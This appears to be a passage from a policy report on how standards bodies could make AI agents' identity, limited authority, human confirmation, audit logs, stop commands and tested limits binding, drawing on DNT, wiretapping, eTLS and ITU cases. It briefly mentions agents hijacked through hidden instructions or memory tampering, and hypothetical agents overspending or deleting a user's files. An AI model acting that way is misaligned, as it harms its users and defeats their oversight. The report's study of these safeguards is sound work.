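| | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control | AIPREF and the shared opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | A browser, for its user | A browser, for its user | A website, for its content |
| Request | Do not track me across sites | Do not sell or share my data | Do not train generative AI on this |
| Who has to act | Websites and advertising companies | The same, where state law applies | AI developers |
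| Legal duty | Disclosure only, in California | To honour it, in about a dozen states | Indirect, through EU rules |
| Result | Two Notes and little compliance | Incomplete compliance, with penalties | Four pledges and no standard |

Like DNT, AIPREF states a preference without obliging anyone to follow it, and compliance is hard to check. A website's operator can see a crawler arrive but not whether the site's pages end up in a training set, just as a DNT user couldn't see what an advertising network did with her data. Cornelißen (2026), in *Gemeinsames robots.txt-Signal gegen KI-Training* (a German article on the shared signal), describes AIPREF as a request, not a block.

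The signal's meaning also varies by company, as DNT's did. Kelley's draft covers only training, but Rijo reports that at Google the same entry will also keep a site out of Gemini answers that draw on web pages. Microsoft will handle use in such answers through a separate setting on each page. A news site that objects only to training could therefore lose visibility in Google's AI answers but not in Microsoft's.

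In other respects AIPREF has better prospects. DNT needed thousands of advertising companies to give up revenue, whereas a handful of developers train most of the widely used models. Browsers sent the DNT signal to companies that had never promised to honour it, but major recipients of AIPREF's signal have promised in advance. However, OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary, and outsiders cannot easily verify that the companies keep their promise.

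AIPREF also has a stronger legal position than DNT had. Most of the largest American and European model developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which they can use to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories commit to respecting machine-readable preferences, and Cooper says the drafting of the code helped prompt AIPREF. A developer that broke that commitment would have more to explain to a regulator than an advertising company that ignored DNT. AIPREF's legal position is still weaker than GPC's, because the code is voluntary and covers only those who sign it.

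A dispute over defaults could still arise. Under Kelley's draft, blocking all crawlers does not count as an objection to training, so a site that objects needs the specific entry. A hosting company could add that entry to millions of customers' sites at once, as Microsoft turned on Do Not Track for its browser's users. AI companies would have less basis for dismissing the entry, because Keller and Thomson do not require a preference to reflect a deliberate choice by the site's owner. They warn only that a preference in robots.txt shows which server it came from, not whose wish it expresses.

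None of this yet helps a shop that wants to set terms for AI agents. An agent that opens a page to compare sneaker prices is not training on it, and if the agent returns a summary, that does not count as "search" either. This use would come closest to the category that AIPREF has not agreed on.

### W3C work on agents

The W3C's main efforts on agents are in community groups, which anyone can join without paying dues and which need only five supporters to start. These groups can publish reports, but the reports are not W3C standards and do not go through the membership review and Formal Objections that a standard must get through. Patent protection is also weaker, because contributors initially license only their own contributions. A report can become a standard only if the W3C charters a working group to take it up.

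The AI Agent Protocol Community Group, which started in 2025, wants to develop open protocols that let agents find, identify and work with each other across the web. Its aims overlap with those of A2A and the IETF's DAWN.

The Semantic Agent Communication Community Group works on what agents' messages mean. Its draft charter covers identity, delegation, agents' capabilities, how to model intent, and "semantic logs" of what an agent did. With shared definitions, two companies' systems would interpret "may spend up to $200 on shoes" the same way. If the group can't agree, the people who maintain its texts may choose an option with substantial support, and those who disagree may keep a rival version. This avoids deadlock, but a safety rule that only some members dislike could end up in one version and not the other.

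WebMCP has more backing from browser makers. Engineers from Google and Microsoft developed it in the Web Machine Learning Community Group, which published a draft report in early 2026, and Google added an experimental version to Chrome. WebMCP lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the user's browser. The sneaker shop's page could offer an "add to basket" tool, so the agent would not have to guess which button to press. The tools run inside the page, so if the user has already signed in, the agent can use them with her account's permissions.

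| Property | AI Agent Protocol group | Semantic Agent Communication group | WebMCP (early 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A central aim | In scope | The browser knows which site offers a tool; the site gets no proof of who made the agent |
| Limited and revocable authority | No settled requirement | Delegation in scope | No limits beyond those of the user's own session |
| Human confirmation | No settled requirement | Not named in the scope | A tool can ask the user, but need not |
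| Auditable records | No settled requirement | Logs in scope | Not covered |
| Ability to stop | No settled requirement | Not named in the scope | Closing the page removes its tools; no command stops the agent |
| Tested limits on behaviour | No settled requirement | Tests of message format, not of conduct | Not covered |

DNT's history suggests that the easiest gaps in WebMCP to close would be those that a rule for browsers could address. All the major browsers implemented DNT, but it failed among the much larger number of sites. Only a few companies would have to implement a rule such as "the browser MUST ask the user before an agent calls a tool marked as a payment". The rule would still depend on shops to mark their payment tools honestly, but they would have some reason to do so, because a confirmed order is harder for a customer to dispute. A rule that every shop must build its own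 confirmation step would face the same problem as DNT's compliance document, which depended on sites to adopt it.

If the W3C charters a working group on agents, the charter could leave out safety even if no one opposes work on it. In 2015 the W3C was drafting a charter for the Web of Things, its standards for connected devices. Raggett (2015), a member of its staff, proposed excluding binding specifications for security, privacy and resilience. He called these topics important but said it was "not yet completely clear" what the W3C should do about them. James Lynn of Hewlett-Packard had argued that the group should work this out as one of its tasks. The Web of Things group later published its security and privacy guidelines as a Note, the same status as the two DNT documents.

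## Wiretapping requirements refused by the IETF and written by ETSI

Police in many countries can order a phone company to copy a suspect's calls, and the law requires the company to be able to do it. In the late 1990s, as phone calls were starting to move onto the internet, an IETF working group was designing a protocol for internet phone switches. Some participants asked whether the protocol should support wiretapping. The IETF refused to write wiretapping requirements into its standards, while ETSI, the European telecoms standards institute, wrote standards for wiretapping. Nearly twenty years later the two bodies disagreed again, over a way for companies to decrypt traffic in their own data centres. The two disputes are close to a natural experiment on whether the venue matters.

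### The IETF's refusal

The IETF's leaders opened a mailing list to debate the question, which drew close to 500 subscribers, and then took it to a full meeting in Washington in November 1999, where 29 people spoke. Bradner (1999), in *When in Washington*, reported little support for adding wiretapping features. But so many people abstained in the show of hands that there was no rough consensus (which he put at 80 per cent or more) against all such work either. He also corrected press reports that the FBI had raised the issue.

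In May 2000, the IETF announced in *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (RFC 2804) that it would not consider requirements for wiretapping when it wrote standards (IETF, 2000). One reason was that wiretapping laws vary between countries and IETF protocols are used in all of them, so the IETF's leaders thought the work belonged in bodies that answer to a single legal system.

They also had security reasons. A system that lets a third party listen in secret can't guarantee its users' privacy, and the extra complexity makes accidental flaws more likely. A wiretapping function therefore weakens a system even when nobody is using it. The leaders also doubted that such a function would help the police much. Existing network tools could already copy unencrypted traffic, and if callers encrypted their own conversation, they saw no engineering solution that would let anyone else understand it.

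The main argument against refusing was that phone companies had to obey the law, so somebody would design the feature, and it was better to do the work where the technology had been developed. RFC 2804 partly accommodates this view. The IETF's leaders took no position on the morality of wiretapping, and they wanted engineers to publish their interception methods so that others could look for weaknesses. In October 2004 Cisco's design for lawful interception came out as an informational RFC, which is not a standard. Its first author, Fred Baker, had chaired the IETF when it adopted RFC 2804, and he pointed readers to the design in *New Rules On Internet Wiretapping Challenged* (Baker, 2005).

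### Who wrote the interception standards

By its own count, ETSI had more than 900 member organisations from 64 countries in 2022, including companies, universities and governments. The EU recognises it as an official European standards body, so it also writes standards that support EU laws. In August 2026 it began the approval process for 17 such standards for the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, according to *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026).

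ETSI's committee on lawful interception brings together law enforcement agencies, governments and regulators, communications companies and equipment makers (ETSI, 2026). That list does not include privacy groups or phone users. The committee's mandate dates from a 1995 resolution of EU governments in support of lawful interception. *Terms of Reference for Technical Committee (TC) Lawful Interception (LI)* (ETSI, 2024) makes the committee responsible for turning police needs into technical specifications.

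Those specifications cover each step of an interception. The police send the phone company a warrant through a standard electronic interface. The company sets its network to copy communications linked to one identifier, such as the number on a SIM card, and delivers the copies through a second interface, the handover interface. 3GPP, a partnership of seven standards bodies from Europe, North America and Asia, has its own interception group for mobile networks. According to ETSI's *Protocol and procedures for Lawful Interception (LI)* (2024), the group specifies both the interfaces inside the network and the handover to the police. ETSI says most countries outside the EU also require interception and generally follow its standards or a version of them.

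Both bodies separated technical questions from legal ones but drew opposite conclusions, so calling work "technical" does not predict whether a body will accept it. The IETF's leaders saw the lawfulness of a wiretap as a legal matter that varied by country, which gave them a reason to leave the whole subject alone. ETSI's *TC LI* describes the committee's standards as "exclusively of technical nature". Legislators had already decided who must intercept what, so the committee could treat the rest as engineering.

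ETSI has made less progress on encrypted messaging. ETSI's *Lawful Interception (LI); Study on LI for Encrypted Electronic Communications Services (ECS)* (2026), a draft from January, lists what an interception system for such services would need. The police would have to receive readable messages without the target noticing. The target's encryption could be no weaker than other users', no employee could spy on anyone alone, and auditors could check every interception. The chapter on possible solutions is still empty. With a mandate and the right members, ETSI has been able to list requirements, but it has not yet produced the engineering solution that the IETF's leaders could not see in 2000.

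### Fresh keys and fixed keys

The second dispute concerned TLS, the IETF protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A browser and a server need a shared key before they can exchange encrypted data, and in TLS 1.3 they usually agree on one using a method called Diffie-Hellman. In its simplest form, both sides know two public numbers, *g* and *p*, and do all arithmetic modulo *p* (keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*). The browser picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*^*a*, and the server picks a secret number *b* and sends *g*^*b*. Each raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, so both arrive at *g*^(*ab*), from which they derive the key. An eavesdropper sees *g*^*a* and *g*^*b* but can't feasibly work out the key without *a* or *b*.

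TLS 1.3 was designed so that both sides pick fresh secrets for each connection and then discard them. An attacker who breaks into the server next year therefore can't decrypt traffic recorded today, a property called forward secrecy. Earlier versions also allowed a method, dropped in TLS 1.3, in which the browser protected its secret with the server's long-lived key. Banks and other companies put copies of that key on monitoring equipment, which decrypted traffic inside their data centres to look for malware, stolen data and faults.

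*TLS Visibility Inside the Data Center* (Fenter and Witty, 2016), written by two representatives of these companies, asked the IETF to work with them on a replacement. *Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3* (Green, Droms and colleagues, 2017) then proposed letting a server use the same *b* for every connection and give the monitoring equipment a copy. When *g*^*a* goes past, the equipment raises it to the power of *b* to get the key. Browsers would need no changes, and a user would see nothing unusual.

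At a meeting in Prague in July 2017, the chairs asked participants to hum for or against working on the problem, and the room was evenly split, according to Housley (2017). Housley, who co-wrote the proposal, wished the chairs had also asked about a version that needed the browser's agreement. That October, *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter* (Housley and Droms, 2017) proposed such a version, in which both browser and server would have to grant access explicitly. This addressed the complaint about secrecy but required software changes at both ends.

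The working group discussed this version in London in March 2018 and did not adopt it. Tony Rutkowski, who had followed the meeting remotely, concluded in the thread *the IETF participant choice* (2018) that the IETF would not take on the solution, although its supporters had explained their need very well. Another participant replied that it was premature to weaken TLS before anyone had analysed the alternatives. According to Gillmor, the first proposal failed largely because it changed TLS's security model in ways that cryptographers had studied little.

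### ETSI's variant and its name

In October 2018 ETSI's cybersecurity committee published a specification with a fixed server key and called it "enterprise TLS", or eTLS. ETSI (2018) described it as "created by industry, for industry". The committee argued in *CYBER; Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (2018) that companies unable to inspect TLS 1.3 traffic might block it, which would push users back to older and less secure protocols.

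The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that anyone who stole the fixed key could decrypt every connection that had used it. It also feared that public websites would adopt the method, deliberately or by accident. It argued that companies could instead log data on their own servers and leave out passwords and other secrets. In the mailing-list thread *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management*, Stephen Farrell called ETSI "easily open to capture" for finishing work that the IETF had found no consensus to start. Salz (2018) noted in the same thread that companies could pass session keys to a monitoring system without altering TLS. This would have required expensive changes to equipment they already owned, which he thought the supporters wanted to avoid.

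The IETF could not stop ETSI from publishing eTLS, but it controlled the name "TLS". In 2017 its security directors complained about an earlier ETSI project called mcTLS, and ETSI replied that it did not plan to use "TLS" except to refer to the IETF's standards. On 5 December 2018 the directors reminded ETSI of this reply (IETF, 2018). They argued that eTLS's fixed key broke the assumptions behind TLS 1.3, making it a different protocol that needed a different name. They also objected that eTLS reserved an address, "/etls/keys", on every website that used it, although a site's addresses belong to its owner.

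ETSI conceded both points but kept the fixed key. In March 2019 it renamed the protocol "Enterprise Transport Security" (ETS), and by May it was registering a new address through the IETF's procedure.

No public figures appear to exist on how many companies use ETS. ETSI designed it for traffic inside corporate networks, which outsiders can't observe, and ordinary browsers connect to an ETS server as if it were running normal TLS 1.3. According to EFF, ETSI also sought government backing by asking NIST to delay new guidelines on TLS 1.3 and recommend eTLS instead.

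### Membership, mandate and legal duty

Formal decision rules explain only part of the difference in outcomes. The interception committee's terms of reference from 2002 made consensus the preferred method (ETSI), as it was at the IETF. But consensus is much easier to reach among police forces that want interception and companies that have to provide it than in an open meeting where anyone can object. The IETF's rule also favoured the objectors, who did not need a majority because nothing happened if the room was evenly split.

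The interception standards spread mainly because phone companies had a legal duty to support interception. If ETSI had refused as well, they would still have had to comply, probably with a different specification in each country. ETSI's standards made compliance cheaper and more uniform. In the TLS dispute, no law required companies to use fixed keys, though some cited their compliance duties as a reason for inspecting traffic. Even without a standard, a bank could have reused the same secret on its own servers, because browsers would have accepted it. ETSI's text mainly helped the makers of monitoring equipment build products that worked together.

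The IETF's refusals had a clearer effect on everyone else, because they kept wiretapping functions out of its standards and left fresh keys as the normal practice in TLS 1.3. The venue therefore influenced what ordinary users got by default, though the IETF could not stop others from building the alternative.

The case has two weaknesses as a test of whether the venue matters. Supporters of fixed keys went to ETSI after failing at the IETF, presumably because they expected a better reception, so ETSI's acceptance may reflect who went there as much as how ETSI works. The two disputes also differ. RFC 2804 counts monitoring as wiretapping only if neither the sender nor any recipient knows about the third party. A bank that monitors its own servers is a recipient and does know, so the policy did not strictly cover its request.

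### Differences from AI agents

Developers of AI agents have no comparable duty to build in interception, and most of the six safety properties have no equally powerful sponsor. When the IETF turned the banks down, they had the resources to start again at ETSI. A consumer group that can staff only one venue could not do that if its proposal for a mandatory stop command were refused, and no police force or equipment maker would need such a standard. Payment confirmation has better prospects because card companies have their own reasons to want proof that a customer agreed.

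Many safety rules for agents also need cooperation between companies, which fixed keys did not. A shop can't check proof of the user's approval unless the agent's maker sends it in a format the shop understands. If one body required such proof and another published a rival format that left it out, shops and agent makers would have to choose one. The venue could therefore matter more for these rules than it did for TLS.

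A legal duty would be harder to enforce on agents than on phone companies. CERT.at's *Lawful access to encrypted data* (2026), a post from Austria's computer emergency team by a member of the EU's expert group on the subject, explains why phone-style interception has not carried over to internet messaging. Each country used to have a few phone companies, all under local law. Messaging services are numerous and often based abroad, and anyone can remove an unwanted feature from open-source software and run the result. The same applies to open-source agents. A law requiring a stop command would reach the large commercial products first, and someone determined to avoid it could run a modified agent.

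Audit records for agents could bring the wiretapping question back to the IETF. RFC 2804's definition of wiretapping includes later inspection of logs that a company kept for another purpose, and the IETF's leaders warned that tools built for one purpose tend to be used for others. The police, as well as someone seeking a refund, could want AUDIT's records. If a government wanted the standard to include secret access to them, the IETF would probably refuse under its existing policy. The government could then take the request to ETSI, where police forces already help write the standards.

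## Agent identity at the ITU, where governments vote

The ITU has taken up the questions of who owns an agent and whether anyone should trust it, which the IETF's working groups have largely left to others. On 9 July 2026, at its AI for Good summit in Geneva, the ITU announced a Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI. It uses focus groups to gather experts, including non-members, before it starts drafting a standard.

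The co-chairs are Debora Comparin and Amir Banifatemi. An ITU meeting summary lists Comparin's employer as Thales, a French company that makes passports and other identity systems. According to ITU (2026), the group will write common definitions, reference architectures for identity and agent discovery, frameworks for managing trust over an agent's lifetime, and a roadmap for later standards. It also plans security benchmarks for the "continuous assessment" of agents. For example, a shop might accept an agent that buys one pair of sneakers, then stop trusting it when it orders 400 pairs a minute later, even though its credentials have not changed.

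Anyone from an ITU member country can join for free with an ITU user account. The ITU has 194 member states, so that covers nearly everyone. A consumer group that can't afford a study group's fees could take part here.

### Governance work inside a technical scope

The ITU terms of reference exclude protocols for agents, "AI governance" and the content of digital IDs, which they call a national matter. But an annex lists work that participants could propose, and some of it amounts to governance. One proposed study covers when a human should intervene, how to escalate a problem, what an audit trail has to contain and who is accountable. The terms of reference label some of this work "technical-policy". The exclusion may be meant to reassure governments that want the ITU to stay out of AI policy, though the document gives no reason for it.

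The group therefore combines technical and governance work more than the IETF's groups do. AUDIT's draft charter, for instance, covers the format of a record but excludes auditing policies. The focus group reports to Study Group 17, the ITU's security committee. The table compares the focus group's possible work with drafts in Study Group 17.

| Property | Possible work for the focus group | Related draft in Study Group 17 |
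|---|---|---|
| Identity | A "stack" that separates identification, authentication, authorisation and delegation | A data model that ties an agent to its controller |
| Limited and revocable authority | What a proof of delegation should contain; when trust weakens or ends | Requirements for agents that call tools or other agents |
| Human confirmation | Triggers for human intervention; requirements for payments | None by name |
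| Auditable records | Requirements for audit trails | A signed "manifest" of an agent's declared intent and scope |
| Ability to stop | Enforcement of trust decisions while an agent runs, but no stop command | None by name |
| Tested limits on behaviour | Benchmarks for safety and human oversight; measures of observed behaviour | Methods for evaluating an agent's security |

This list of possible studies covers more of the six properties than MCP or A2A does, but none of it is a requirement. It is weakest on the ability to stop an agent. If an agent loses its trusted status, other systems may refuse to deal with it. Their refusal would keep it from buying more shoes but not from deleting its user's files.

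The focus group planned its first meeting for 30 November and 1 December at UNESCO in Paris, hosted by the French Interior Ministry, according to the Secure Identity Alliance's *SAVE THE DATE! Paris Week 2026*. The meeting fell in the same week as a trade fair for payment and identification technology, so suppliers of identity systems could easily attend. The ITU does not appear to have published any results yet. The second meeting is due in Geneva on 19 January 2027, the day before Study Group 17's meeting begins.

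### How a report becomes a Recommendation

The focus group approves its texts by consensus and submits a final report to Study Group 17 when it closes. The report has no force of its own. To turn it into a Recommendation, Study Group 17 would have to open a project, draft the text and take it through one of the ITU's two approval procedures, in which governments make the final decision.

Outsiders have less access at this stage because Study Group 17's plenary meetings are closed to them, though its chair, Arnaud Taddei, can invite experts free of charge. Suppose a consumer group persuaded the focus group to recommend that agents obtain confirmation before an irreversible payment. To defend the rule in the study group, the consumer group would have to get an invitation, pay a fee or win a government's support, and a single government could still block the rule.

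A finished Recommendation is voluntary unless a state adopts it, for example in a law, a telecoms licence or the terms of a public contract. The Next Web's *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026) called the focus group "a slow instrument" and predicted that companies would set their own standards in the meantime.

Even official backing may not be enough to get a standard adopted. According to an ITU article, Taddei has compared standardising agents to developing the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) model. ISO and the ITU's predecessor committee developed OSI from the late 1970s as a full set of rules for connecting computers, and from 1990 the US government required its agencies to buy products that followed it. Most buyers chose the internet's protocols anyway, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995.

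The ITU did succeed with X.509, a format for digital certificates that began as part of a directory standard meant for OSI networks. Nearly every secure website now uses a version that the IETF adapted for the internet. This history suggests that an ITU format can spread without a government requiring it, as long as the people who build the internet's software find it useful. The focus group may study whether X.509 can serve agents too.

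### Twenty-five drafts and a request to the IETF

ITU-T Study Group 17 started work on agents without waiting for the focus group. Its *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026), a formal letter to the IETF dated 26 June, lists 25 projects, 17 of which the group opened at a single meeting that month. By the date of the letter it had approved none, though one text, on security requirements for AI systems, had reached the stage at which the ITU asks governments for their views under its traditional procedure.

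Ten of the 25 are labelled as technical reports, which inform readers but do not set requirements. One report will list security weaknesses in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, including hostile instructions hidden in content and tampering with an agent's memory. Another proposes "telco-grade" identity for agents, which would suit telephone companies because they already issue and check identities on a large scale.

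The data model in the table comes closest to filling the IETF's gap on ownership. It would define the fields that describe an agent and link it to its controller, its underlying model and the policies that apply to it. The shoe shop could use the link to the controller to find out who is responsible for an order that no user admits to placing.

Much of the other work overlaps with OAuth, WIMSE and AUDIT. Study Group 17 acknowledged the risk and asked the IETF's steering group to draw up a table of overlaps by 31 August. It proposed that the two bodies agree on one identity stack for people and agents, starting from an ITU draft, and look for ways to "align the leadership". In July it also invited the OpenID Foundation to join the focus group.

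### Agents in the ITU's other study groups

ETRI (2026), a South Korean research institute, reports that countries competed openly to lead work on AI agents at a meeting of the ITU's Study Group 13, which handles future networks. At that meeting, held from 23 June to 2 July, the ITU's coordination group for AI found that several study groups were developing agent standards in parallel and needed common terms. South Korea chairs the coordination group and led the effort to reconcile the study groups' work.

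Study Group 13 approved 38 new projects at the meeting, including a framework for using AI to run services across several clouds autonomously. The group could also take up work that other bodies already do. The ITU's 2025 report *AI Standards for Global Impact* suggested that standardising interfaces such as A2A and MCP could help telecoms systems work together. Both protocols already have maintainers at the Linux Foundation, who would have little reason to follow a separate ITU version.

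Study Group 21, which handles multimedia, works on "embodied AI", meaning robots and other AI systems with a physical body. In July it accepted a South Korean proposal to keep its existing projects and let a separate focus group develop new ones. ETRI's account of Study Group 11, which writes signalling and testing standards, describes work on video delivery, digital twins and the metaverse, but none on agents.

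### What governments decided in Doha

Every four years the ITU's member states set its direction at a plenipotentiary conference. At the latest conference, held in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026, 158 of the 179 states present signed the Final Acts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. On AI, Gibson reports, they agreed to promote secure and interoperable use, support the development of international standards and help developing countries build skills. The priorities announced afterwards do not mention agents.

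Before the conference, the United States had tried to narrow the ITU's role by proposing an amendment to Resolution 214, the union's 2022 resolution on AI. The amendment would have prohibited work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics, removed references to shared concerns, and replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Tony Rutkowski, the engineer who had followed the TLS dispute, described the amendment in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution* and called the five rival proposals modest. Those proposals came from African, Arab and European groups, from Australia, and jointly from China, India and Viet Nam.

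The public announcements do not include the outcome of the American amendment, and only authorised ITU users can open the provisional Final Acts. If the prohibition passed, a government could cite it against the focus group's studies of human oversight and accountability. It would then matter a good deal whether "technical-policy" counts as governance.

The European Union also wants the ITU to keep to its mandate and avoid duplicating other bodies' work, but it would set different limits. The Council of the EU's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026) supports work with other UN agencies on trustworthy AI and calls for standards based on human rights. A strict ban on ethics would make such standards difficult to develop.

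### What smaller countries gain

All eight companies with guaranteed board seats at MCP's foundation are American, while at the ITU, Egypt's vote counts as much as the United States'. According to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*, Egypt proposed a resolution that directs the ITU's development arm to give technical help with AI, answered other countries' concerns and won consensus for it.

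A small regulator could also require local mobile-money companies to follow an ITU Recommendation on payment agents instead of writing its own rules. If its country has no AI industry, this may be the regulator's only practical way to influence how foreign agents treat the country's citizens.

Countries have equal votes, but one that sends a single official will mostly vote on texts that others wrote. South Korea, by contrast, sent 30 of the roughly 440 people at Study Group 21's July meeting and led work on 11 of the Recommendations that the group advanced there.

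### New IP and the fear of state control

Critics have long feared that the ITU would let governments build control into the internet. The best-known case began in September 2019, when Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry asked an ITU advisory group to start work on "New IP", a new design for the Internet Protocol, which sets the rules for addressing and delivering data. Its backers argued that the existing protocol could not guarantee the delivery times that holographic calls or factory machines would need, and connected poorly with new kinds of network. An ITU focus group on the networks of 2030, chaired by a researcher from Huawei's American research arm, had been doing preparatory work since 2018.

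In March 2020 the Financial Times reported that the design included a "shut up command", which would let a central point in the network cut off a particular address. Huawei denied that the design involved government control. Such a command has a legitimate use, since the victim of a flood of junk traffic could silence its source, but a government could also use it to silence a dissident. A stop command for AI agents would raise the same problem, because the message can have the same format whether the agent's user or a ministry sends it.

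British, Swedish and American delegates opposed New IP, and Russia supported it. The IETF told the ITU it saw no evidence that existing protocols could not evolve to meet the same needs. RIPE NCC, which distributes internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, also objected. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, thought the alarm was overdone because a new protocol spreads only if networks choose to use it.

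The ITU never adopted New IP. Huawei went on to promote "IPv6 Enhanced", partly through a group that ETSI opened in 2021. Some critics saw it as New IP under another name, but it extends the current protocol, whereas New IP called for replacing it.

The failure of New IP is fairly good evidence against the strongest fears about the ITU. A powerful state and its largest companies backed the proposal in the venue where governments have the most formal power, but it failed because the ITU needs near-unanimity and other governments opposed it. The proposal was also conspicuous, since it threatened the work of several established bodies, all of which had the staff to write detailed objections.

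### Surveillance standards that attracted less attention

Proposed standards for facial recognition had fewer well-resourced opponents. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported, from leaked documents, that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the Chinese companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. The suggested uses included police checks in public places and recording attendance at work. Human rights lawyers complained that the drafts went beyond technical specifications into policy. Mehwish Ansari of Article 19, a free-expression group, said that almost no experts on human rights, consumer protection or data protection attended the meetings.

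The ITU had already approved requirements for intelligent video surveillance in 2015, and in June 2019 it approved a design for smart street lights, which can carry cameras. Work on visual surveillance continued in its multimedia study group, which has since merged into Study Group 21. The effect of these standards is harder to establish. The Financial Times noted that governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy. But a city may have chosen Chinese cameras for their price, or for the loan that came with them, and would have bought them even if no standard existed.

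The two cases suggest that consensus protects people only if a participant objects. Free entry to the new focus group helps because a privacy group can now attend at the start. But the privacy group would still have to follow 25 drafts in a study group where it has no seat, and most of the drafts have titles that would interest few journalists.

Some of this work could serve surveillance as well as safety. The focus group may study how to infer an agent's intent from its actions, which could expose a hijacked agent but also reveal what its user is trying to do. Flanagan asks why anyone wants to identify agents, and what that means for the people behind them. A shop would want a data model that links an agent to its controller so that it knows whom to refund or bill. A government that required every agent to carry its user's national ID could use the same link to learn whose agent had read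 a banned newspaper. As with AUDIT's records, much depends on who has access, and the study group could call that a national matter and leave it out of the standard.

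## ISO/IEC and European standards with legal effect

An ITU Recommendation binds companies only where a government adopts it. The EU's harmonised standards for AI gain legal effect more directly, as soon as the European Commission cites them.

Two committees write the main ISO/IEC and European AI standards. Subcommittee 42 (SC 42) of JTC 1 writes the international ones. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, JTC 21 adopts international standards from bodies such as SC 42 and also writes its own to support EU law.

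### What a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 shows

SC 42 had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from a Luxembourg government site. The best known is the management-system standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. To earn a certificate, an organisation has to:

- define which of its activities the management system covers;
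- adopt an AI policy and make named people responsible for it;
- assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people and society;
- choose controls for those risks, compare them with a list of 38 in an annex, and justify any it leaves out;
- audit itself, report the results to management and correct what went wrong.

Suppose the maker of the shoe-buying agent has a certificate, and the agent orders 400 pairs instead of one. At the next audit, the auditor would ask whether the company had assessed the risk of wrong purchases, who dealt with the complaint and whether anyone looked for the cause. If the answers are satisfactory, the company keeps its certificate. The auditor does not have to run 1,000 test purchases with the agent. The company may also have defined its system so that the certificate covers a customer-service chatbot but not the shopping agent.

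The certificate still has some value, because a company that has to investigate its mistakes is more likely to fix them. But a buyer who wants to know how often the agent exceeds its limits needs test results.

The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for a different reason. Article 17 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and the Commission examined whether the international standard would meet that requirement. In a reply to the EU's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission (2026) said that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in how they define "risk" and in the purpose of their management systems. ISO's management standards measure risk against the organisation's own objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a hiring tool that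 rejects older applicants might pose a serious risk to them even if it poses little risk to its maker's business.

### SC 42's projects and agents

SC 42's basic vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, has defined an AI agent since 2022 as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. This definition covers both robot vacuum cleaners and shopping agents. It does not mention tools, credentials or authority passed from one agent to another, which cause most of the problems described in earlier sections.

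Portail Qualité lists 13 of SC 42's main projects, and none has "agent" in its title. Some of the 35 it leaves out may concern agents. The listed projects that come closest cover logging (ISO/IEC 24970), human oversight (ISO/IEC 42105), AI testing (the ISO/IEC 42119 series) and the data an AI incident report should contain (ISO/IEC 25870). All four were still in development in July.

Their scope is general. The logging standard in a resolution by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) would describe common capabilities and set requirements for an "information model", meaning the kinds of data an AI system's event log should hold. That is broad enough to include agents, but a log format designed for any AI system may have no field for the person who authorised an agent's purchase. The oversight project is guidance, so it would make recommendations but set no requirements. The ITU's security committee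 has 25 projects on agents and covers the subject in much more detail, though most of its work is at least as far from completion as these projects.

### From an article of law to a cited standard

Two articles of the AI Act correspond closely to the safety properties in this report. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Neither article gives a log format or a number of seconds. Those details come from standards, in five steps:

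1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request. It made the first one for AI in 2023 and replaced it in 2025, after the Act had passed. The current request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43.
2. JTC 21 drafts the standards, using experts whom national bodies appoint. A public enquiry follows, in which anyone may comment, and the national bodies vote.
3. The Commission assesses the finished text.
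4. If the text passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.
5. The law then presumes that a system which conforms to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission's request notes that this also works for part of a standard, so a text could earn the presumption for Article 12 and not for Article 14.

The European Parliament or a member state can object after the citation, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw it.

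The assessment in step 3 uses a checklist agreed by CEN-CENELEC and the Commission. According to the European Commission, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. For example, "The system halts within five seconds of a stop command" would meet these criteria, but "The provider employs competent supervisors" would not. If JTC 21 follows the checklist, its texts will be much easier to test than MCP's recommendation that users should be able to refuse a tool call.

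### Which agents the rules reach

Articles 12 and 14 apply only to high-risk systems. These are AI systems in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for uses the Act lists, including hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. An agent that buys sneakers falls into neither category. The rule about confirming irreversible payments therefore could not become binding in this way, even if JTC 21 wrote it into a standard and every national body voted for it.

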